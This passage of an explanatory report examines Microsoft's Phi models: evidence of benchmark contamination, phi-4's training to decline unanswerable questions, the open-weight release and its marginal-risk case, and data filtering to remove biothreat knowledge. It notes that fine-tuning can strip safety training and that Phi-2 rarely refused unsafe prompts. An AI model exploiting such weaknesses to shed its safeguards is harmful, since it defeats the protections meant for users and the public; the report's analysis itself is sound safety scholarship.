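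The retraining is good evidence that near-copies among the exercises added little to phi-1's total score, but weaker evidence that phi-1 was better than StarCoder at programming. The heavier pruning cut phi-1's lead from 15 problems to 6, and a lead that small could easily be chance. On the 48 problems least like any exercise, the retrained phi-1 solved 13 and StarCoder solved 15. Matching a model twelve times its size was still impressive, but phi-1's advantage came from problems that resembled its exercises.

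A second check supports the same conclusion. People who had not seen the exercises wrote 50 unusual programming problems, and GPT-4 graded the logic of the models' answers. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, although phi-1 had led by 17 points on HumanEval. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score "significantly higher", but one point on 50 problems is not a meaningful difference.

The grading gave credit for partly correct answers, so scores should generally have been higher than on HumanEval. All the models that had not trained on the exercises did score 6 to 17 points higher, but phi-1 and a smaller version, which had trained on them, gained at most one point. We would expect this if the exercises had been especially good practice for HumanEval.

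### The dispute over phi-1.5

phi-1.5 extended the textbook method to common sense and school mathematics in September 2023. Susan Zhang, an AI researcher, soon posted examples on Twitter in which the model solved mathematics problems laid out as in a benchmark but failed after slight changes to the layout. She argued that it had memorised test data. The phi-1.5 authors responded publicly, but outsiders could not settle the matter without the training data.

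The same month, the researcher Rylan Schaeffer published a satire called "Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need". It describes a tiny model, phi-CTNL (pronounced "fictional"), that gets perfect benchmark scores after training only on the benchmarks. The satire shows how easily contamination can produce a good score, but it isn't evidence about what was in Phi's data.

Zhang's examples gave reason to suspect that the test had leaked, but they don't prove it. A model trained heavily on one format can also fail when the format changes. Gunasekar and colleagues had already reported that phi-1 handled grammatical mistakes and unfamiliar styles poorly, which they attributed to the uniformity of its training data.

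In December, Microsoft Research acknowledged in *Phi-2* that many public benchmarks might leak into training data, and it pointed to its earlier study of phi-1. That study covered Python exercises, so it could not show whether leakage inflated the newer models' scores in mathematics or common sense. Microsoft also reported that phi-2 beat Mistral's 7B model on average in internal tests, which outsiders cannot check.

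### Fresh arithmetic problems

The data company Scale AI ran a more direct test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems. A model that had memorised GSM8K should do worse on the new set.

Human annotators wrote the new problems without help from language models. They looked at three GSM8K examples and aimed for problems that took a set number of steps to solve. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answer differed from the intended one. The team also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, since larger numbers are harder for models.

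Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k only works if the two sets are equally difficult, and several checks suggest that they are. People asked to pick out one GSM1k problem from among four GSM8K problems succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both sets.

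These Phi results come from the latest version of the study. Phi-3 came in versions that accept either 4,000 or 128,000 tokens of text.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 |
| phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Phi-3-mini (4K) | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 |
| Phi-3-mini (128K) | 75.7 | 74.6 | 1.1 |
| Phi-3-medium (4K) | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 |
| Phi-3-medium (128K) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 |

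All six Phi models did worse on the new problems. The smallest drops could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all six fell. Phi was not unusual among small open models. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct fell by 6.2 points, while GPT-4o fell by only 0.2.

The size of each drop is less certain than its direction. With a different prompt, phi-2's drop shrank to 3.4 points and the 128K Phi-3-mini's grew to 3.5.

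To look for signs of memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured how predictable each model found the GSM8K test questions:

(1/c) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gives each token xᵢ given the earlier ones, and c is the number of characters in the text. A value closer to zero means that the model predicted the text better, as one would expect if the text had been in its training data. Dividing by the number of characters allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

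Models that assigned higher probability to the test questions tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that some models partly memorised the test. But the correlation is weak and describes many models together, so it cannot show that Phi memorised any of the questions.

Some models were clear exceptions. One model's score dropped sharply although the questions were relatively unpredictable to it. The questions were predictable to the Llemma models, and the developers had found a few of them in the training data, but these models' scores hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models can also overfit indirectly, for example if developers collect training data that resembles a benchmark or choose the saved version of a model that scores best on it.

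Most of Phi's ability at this kind of arithmetic carried over to new problems. phi-2 still solved just over half of the problems in GSM1k, close to the score of Llama 2 70B, which has about 25 times as many parameters. But GSM1k copies GSM8K's style so closely that it cannot show how much of this ability came from practice on that style.

### The November 2024 mathematics contests

Microsoft tested phi-4 on questions that could not have leaked into its training data. It used the November 2024 AMC 10 and AMC 12, multiple-choice math contests for American school students, which came out after the team had collected all its training data. The team did not use them until it had fixed the training settings for its final candidate models.

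The four test papers contain 78 different questions. A correct answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, for a maximum of 150 per paper. Guessing every answer would earn about 30. Abdin and colleagues report that phi-4 beat models of similar size and much larger ones. They give no exact score in the text, but write that all three candidate versions averaged above 89.

The Phi-4 Technical Report averages the results over repeated runs, and gives the number of runs as 100 in one place and 10 in another. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but the result still depends on the same 78 questions.

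The contest questions did not exist when phi-4's data was collected, so the data could not have included copies or reworded versions of them. Phi-4's contest results also make it unlikely that leaks account for most of its success on MATH, a public set of competition problems. But leaks could still have raised its MATH score of 80.4%. To rule that out, Microsoft would need to test phi-4 on new problems matched to MATH in difficulty, as GSM1k's were to GSM8K.

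Testing a model on a new contest paper does not rule out that it trained on similar problems, because new AMC papers resemble old ones, and years of old papers are online with solutions. A good score is weak evidence of how the model will do on other kinds of reasoning, though someone who wants help with competition mathematics may not care where its skill came from.

### Where phi-4 does well and badly

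phi-4's scores on other tests vary widely. Microsoft ran all of the tests below itself. Qwen 2.5 14B is an open model of the same size from Alibaba.

| Test | phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 80.4 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 42.9 | 50.6 |
| LiveBench (mixed, regularly updated) | 47.6 | 46.6 | 57.6 |
| PhiBench (Microsoft's internal test) | 56.2 | 49.8 | 72.4 |
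| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 63.0 | 78.7 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 5.4 | 39.4 |

The phi-4 team wrote PhiBench's questions itself and made sure they were not in the pretraining data. PhiBench includes tasks that common benchmarks leave out, such as debugging code and finding errors in proofs. The team also used it to choose training data and settings, which should have favoured phi-4. But phi-4 still scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o, which it had beaten on MATH and GPQA.

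LiveBench, whose organisers replace questions over time to limit contamination, shows a similar reversal. Phi-4 may do relatively better on the older tests because LiveBench and PhiBench cover a wider range of tasks, including some it was trained on less. Leaked questions could also explain the difference, but this is less likely because phi-4 also did well on the new AMC papers.

IFEval supports that reading. It checks whether a model follows exact instructions on, for example, length or format, and Abdin and colleagues accept that phi-4's low score reflects a real weakness. They attribute it partly to synthetic data that focused on questions and reasoning, and expect that more data on following instructions would fix it. If so, IFEval scores would rise with targeted training, as mathematics scores did.

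Microsoft's team does not accept the SimpleQA score as a fair measure. Before post-training, phi-4 almost never declined questions it couldn't answer. The team asked it trivia questions repeatedly to find those it usually got wrong, then trained it to decline them. It also trained the model to decline plausible questions with no known answer, such as one asking when an invented person crossed the Atlantic.

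SimpleQA's scoring gives little credit for this. The score, called F1, combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly (R) with the share of its attempted answers that are correct (P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a model guesses on every question and gets 6% right. Its precision (the share of attempted questions it gets right) and recall (the share of all questions it gets right) are both 6%, so its F1 score is also 6%. If it learns to decline 94% of the questions and gets half of the rest right, precision rises to 50% but recall falls to 3%. F1 then drops slightly, to about 5.7%, even though the model now gives wrong answers to 3% of questions instead of 94%.

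Abdin and colleagues are right that the second model is more useful. They report that phi-4 scored higher than Qwen on SimpleQA before post-training. But phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when asked about a made-up name.

Fresh tests also go out of date. Scale AI finished testing models on GSM1k in July 2024, before phi-4 came out, and promised to publish the problems by June 2025. The November 2024 contest papers were already public when Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on solutions from o3-mini, so a high score on them would be much weaker evidence for that model than it was for phi-4.

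## Releasing the weights: what is public and what risk it adds

Microsoft publishes the weights of its Phi models, with model cards and technical reports. It does not publish the pretraining data, the post-training data or the training code, according to *Phi* (European Open Source AI Index, 2026). The unpublished material includes the synthetic text, most of the prompts that produced it and the safety examples from the break-fix cycle.

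Outsiders can therefore measure how a Phi model behaves but cannot check its training data for leaked test questions or red-team prompts.

### From research-only terms to the MIT licence

Microsoft released phi-2 in December 2023 under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. A month later it switched to the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Microsoft Research relicense Phi-2 as MIT*, wrote that the change made an already interesting model significantly more interesting. Microsoft released Phi-3 under the MIT licence from the start.

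phi-4 briefly went back to stricter terms. In December 2024 Microsoft offered it only on its own cloud platform, under a research licence, according to Weights & Biases' *Microsoft releases Phi-4*. Within days, Willison noticed unofficial copies on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 8 January 2025 Microsoft published the weights there itself under the MIT licence, which The Decoder noted allows commercial use. The restricted weeks probably did more to limit who could lawfully sell products built on phi-4 than who could get hold of it.

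### How far outsiders could rebuild the data

Hugging Face tried to reproduce the kind of data that Microsoft had made for phi-1.5, but had few details to work from. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) describe about 20 billion tokens of new textbook-style text based on 20,000 carefully selected topics. The researcher Pratyush Maini complained that they didn't explain how they chose the topics or built the dataset.

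The result, Cosmopedia, contains 25 billion tokens in 30 million files. Generating it took more than 10,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Hugging Face published the text, the prompts and the code.

To test Cosmopedia, Hugging Face trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on it and on 5 billion tokens from other sources. The model beat TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on four tests but trailed phi-1.5. Phi-1.5 is smaller and was trained on fewer tokens (150 billion, counting repeats, against 180 billion), so the text itself probably caused the gap. Hugging Face suggested that Microsoft had used a better generating model, better topics or better prompts. Phi-1.5's data may also have resembled the tests more closely. Nobody can distinguish between these explanations without Microsoft's dataset.

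Outsiders can now make synthetic data on the scale of phi-4's, but they still can't reproduce Microsoft's particular selection. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), most of them at Hugging Face, generated more than a trillion tokens while comparing ways to rephrase web text, and published a dataset and their code.

### Microsoft's argument about marginal risk

In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Haider and colleagues write that releasing the models "does not have a meaningful impact on marginal risk", meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and information already allow. They reason that larger, more advanced models and other open information are already available. They also expect openness to help academic research and work on AI safety, and judge that the benefits outweigh the risks.

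Releasing the weights helps researchers. For instance, Scale AI could run Phi models on its private arithmetic problems without sending the problems to Microsoft. But *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that some research, such as studies of contamination, also needs the training data.

Kapoor and colleagues also set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of an open model, one type of misuse at a time. Microsoft covers some of them for Phi-3:

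| Step | What an assessor should establish | What Microsoft provides |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The misuse, who would attempt it and with what resources | Two profiles of adversarial users; a brief mention of fraud, spam and malware |
| Existing risk | How serious the misuse is without open models | Nothing specific |
| Existing defences | How society already guards against it | Nothing specific |
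| Marginal risk | What the release adds | Benchmark comparisons with other open models, but no red-team results for them |
| Ease of defence | How defences could adapt | Advice to developers on filters and testing |
| Uncertainty | What the conclusion depends on | A list of the models' general limitations |

Microsoft has therefore not shown that the marginal risk is small, though it may well be. Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to seven studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, and this applies to Microsoft's analysis too.

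They also showed that the added risk depends on the type of misuse, so a single statement about "the AI ecosystem" cannot cover every case. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. AI has become far better at finding flaws since then, so that judgement needs redoing. For fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable added risk, because open image models made such pictures much easier to produce.

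Some of the best evidence for Microsoft's position comes from its own tests, in which Phi-2 refused only 3 of 200 unsafe prompts. Anyone who wanted a small model that rarely refuses therefore already had one. Pointing to larger models is a weaker argument, because many of them run on their developers' servers, where the developer can watch for abuse and cut off access, though these safeguards sometimes fail. Phi-3-mini runs on a phone, where Microsoft cannot see what people do with it.

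### What Microsoft gives up by publishing

If testers find a dangerous fault in a model that runs on Microsoft's servers, the company can change or withdraw the model. Once it has released the weights, it can stop offering the file, but it cannot recall existing copies or make people install a corrected version. A release decision therefore has to account for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

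Microsoft also cannot make developers keep the safeguards. They can leave out the content filters that Microsoft recommends, and further training can undo the model's safety training, sometimes without the developer intending it.

Another problem with judging each release against the models already available is that every release adds to them. Phi-2 makes Phi-3 look less risky, and Phi-3 does the same for phi-4. As a hypothetical example, if each of ten releases made some kind of fraud 5% easier than the one before, no single step would look important, but together they would make the fraud about 63% easier (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Microsoft could fairly reply that holding back one model achieves little if competitors publish similar ones. Comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest models, would at least show the cumulative increase.

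Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method also doesn't weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for unforeseen kinds of harm.

Microsoft says developers who build on Phi must supply the missing safeguards themselves. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* recommends filtering the model's inputs and outputs, limiting the length of conversations and doing extra testing before any legal or health use. It also makes developers responsible for complying with the law.

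This advice is sensible for a company that wants a safe product, but a fraudster building on the models will ignore it. Even careful developers lack the safety datasets, so they cannot see which harms the original training covered. Haider and colleagues encourage developers to fine-tune the models further, but report no tests of how well the safety training survives this.

Kapoor and colleagues observe that there are no settled norms for how publishers and users of open models should divide responsibility. They ask publishers to state which precautions they have taken and which they leave to others. Microsoft does much of this for Phi-3, which is helpful, but it has no effect on users who refuse to take the precautions left to them.

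### Can the choice of training data make an open model safer?

A model that never learned something harmful might be harder to misuse than one that learned it and was then trained to refuse. Phi's developers have long suggested that carefully chosen training data has this kind of benefit.

Li and colleagues made the case with phi-1.5, which had no post-training and was trained on almost no ordinary web text. They wrote 86 prompts designed to draw out toxic text and graded the responses by hand. Phi-1.5 failed on 34, compared with 54 for Llama 2 7B and 50 for Falcon 7B. They also asked the models to continue a story told by an AI that had just become self-aware. Falcon's narrator planned to kill people, as in much science fiction, while phi-1.5's reflected on understanding human motives.

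The improvement is plausible, but phi-1.5 still failed on about 40% of the prompts, and Li and colleagues say that it is "not immune". The comparison models also differed from phi-1.5 in size and in many other ways, so the test does not isolate the effect of the data.

Microsoft later reported that phi-2, which also had no safety training, did better on toxicity and bias than open models that did. This is compatible with phi-2 almost never refusing requests, because clean training text can make a model less likely to produce abuse unprompted without teaching it to refuse to help with a crime.

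Selecting training data also has drawbacks. Maini tested phi-1.5 on 120 items of internet slang and found that it did clearly worse than Falcon's 1.3-billion-parameter model. A model that handles informal language poorly may also be worse at recognising insults or threats written in it.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5* that OpenAI had probably followed the Phi recipe. The new models did well on many benchmarks but badly on SimpleQA, and seemed to know little about popular culture. Sébastien Bubeck, who had led work on Phi, had also moved to OpenAI in late 2024.

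Goedecke's explanation was that a company cannot correct an open model after release, so it has a strong safety reason to control everything the model learns, which synthetic data lets it do. He expected this training to make the models perform worse in practice than on benchmarks. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, was more impressed by the models on the day they came out.

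Goedecke calls his theory a bet based on public information, and mentions that he works for GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The evidence is weak, because heavy training on reasoning could produce the same pattern of scores without much synthetic pretraining data. He also describes Phi as trained exclusively on synthetic data, but phi-4 was also trained on organic data. His point about motive holds even if he is wrong about gpt-oss.

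### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger test of data selection. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered text for one model and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data for others.

The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words. This cut 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

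The team tested the models' knowledge with biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text. Safeguards added after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much training.

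Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous text placed in the prompt. A post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of such text helped, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. As O'Brien and colleagues note, a person who can already find the text may not gain much from the model. The study also covered only one field, and its models were fairly weak. Stronger models might infer more of the missing knowledge.

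One of their failed experiments used synthetic data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology texts with false information, hoping to obscure the real facts. Training on these documents gave no convincing benefit beyond filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions.

The experiment supports removing specific dangerous knowledge, which differs from what Microsoft describes doing for Phi. In its training-data summary for phi-4, Microsoft (2025) says it chose data to strengthen reasoning and problem-solving, and to reduce noise and contamination. A filter for educational value could well keep a clear, accurate virology textbook. Phi-4's poor factual recall might limit the information it can give on such subjects, but that would be a side effect, and Microsoft has published no test of it. Models also still need to refuse requests for hate speech and simple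 scams, which take little specialist knowledge to write.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Whether a model counts depends partly on how much computation its training took. A common estimate multiplies parameters by tokens and by 6, for the roughly six operations that each parameter needs per token. For phi-4, this gives:

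6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training operations as an indicative threshold for a general-purpose model that generates language. Phi-4 used more than eight times that many. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings much heavier duties. Phi-4 used about a twelfth of that amount.

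The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to do four main things: keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. It waives the first two for models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model poses systemic risk. Phi-4 appears to qualify for this exemption, but Microsoft would still need to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

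The European Commission explains that the summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow an official template. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027. Microsoft posted its phi-4 summary in November 2025 and added summaries for its Phi-3 models, Phi-4-multimodal and phi-2 the next month.

Phi-2 probably didn't need one. Microsoft trained it for 14 days on 96 A100 chips. At full theoretical speed, those chips could have performed only about 3.6 × 10²² operations in that time.

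According to the phi-4 summary, Microsoft stopped collecting data on 30 June 2024, which supports its claim that the November 2024 mathematics contests were new to the model. Microsoft also licensed some of the material commercially. But it gives the amount of text only as between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens, and when asked about synthetic data, it answered "Yes" without naming the models that generated it. On whether it used personal data, Microsoft replied that it follows all relevant laws.

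In *Phi-4* (2026), researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin gave the summary 33.3% for transparency and 24.54% for usefulness, the lowest usefulness score in their initial research. Whole sections were missing, including the one on data collected from websites. An author could not use the summary to find out whether phi-4 had been trained on her books.

Other companies have published less. Maynard found summaries on the EU template for eleven models from seven providers, including the Phi-4 family, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. *GPAI Training Transparency*, by the Dublin group AIAL, lists 46 models for which the group could find no summary.

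Most developers who adapt phi-4 will not take on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer generally takes them on only if the changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For phi-4, that threshold is about 2.8 × 10²³ operations. Microsoft's own supervised fine-tuning of the model, on 8 billion tokens, used less than 1/400 of the threshold. Other parts of the Act may still apply to the product a developer builds.
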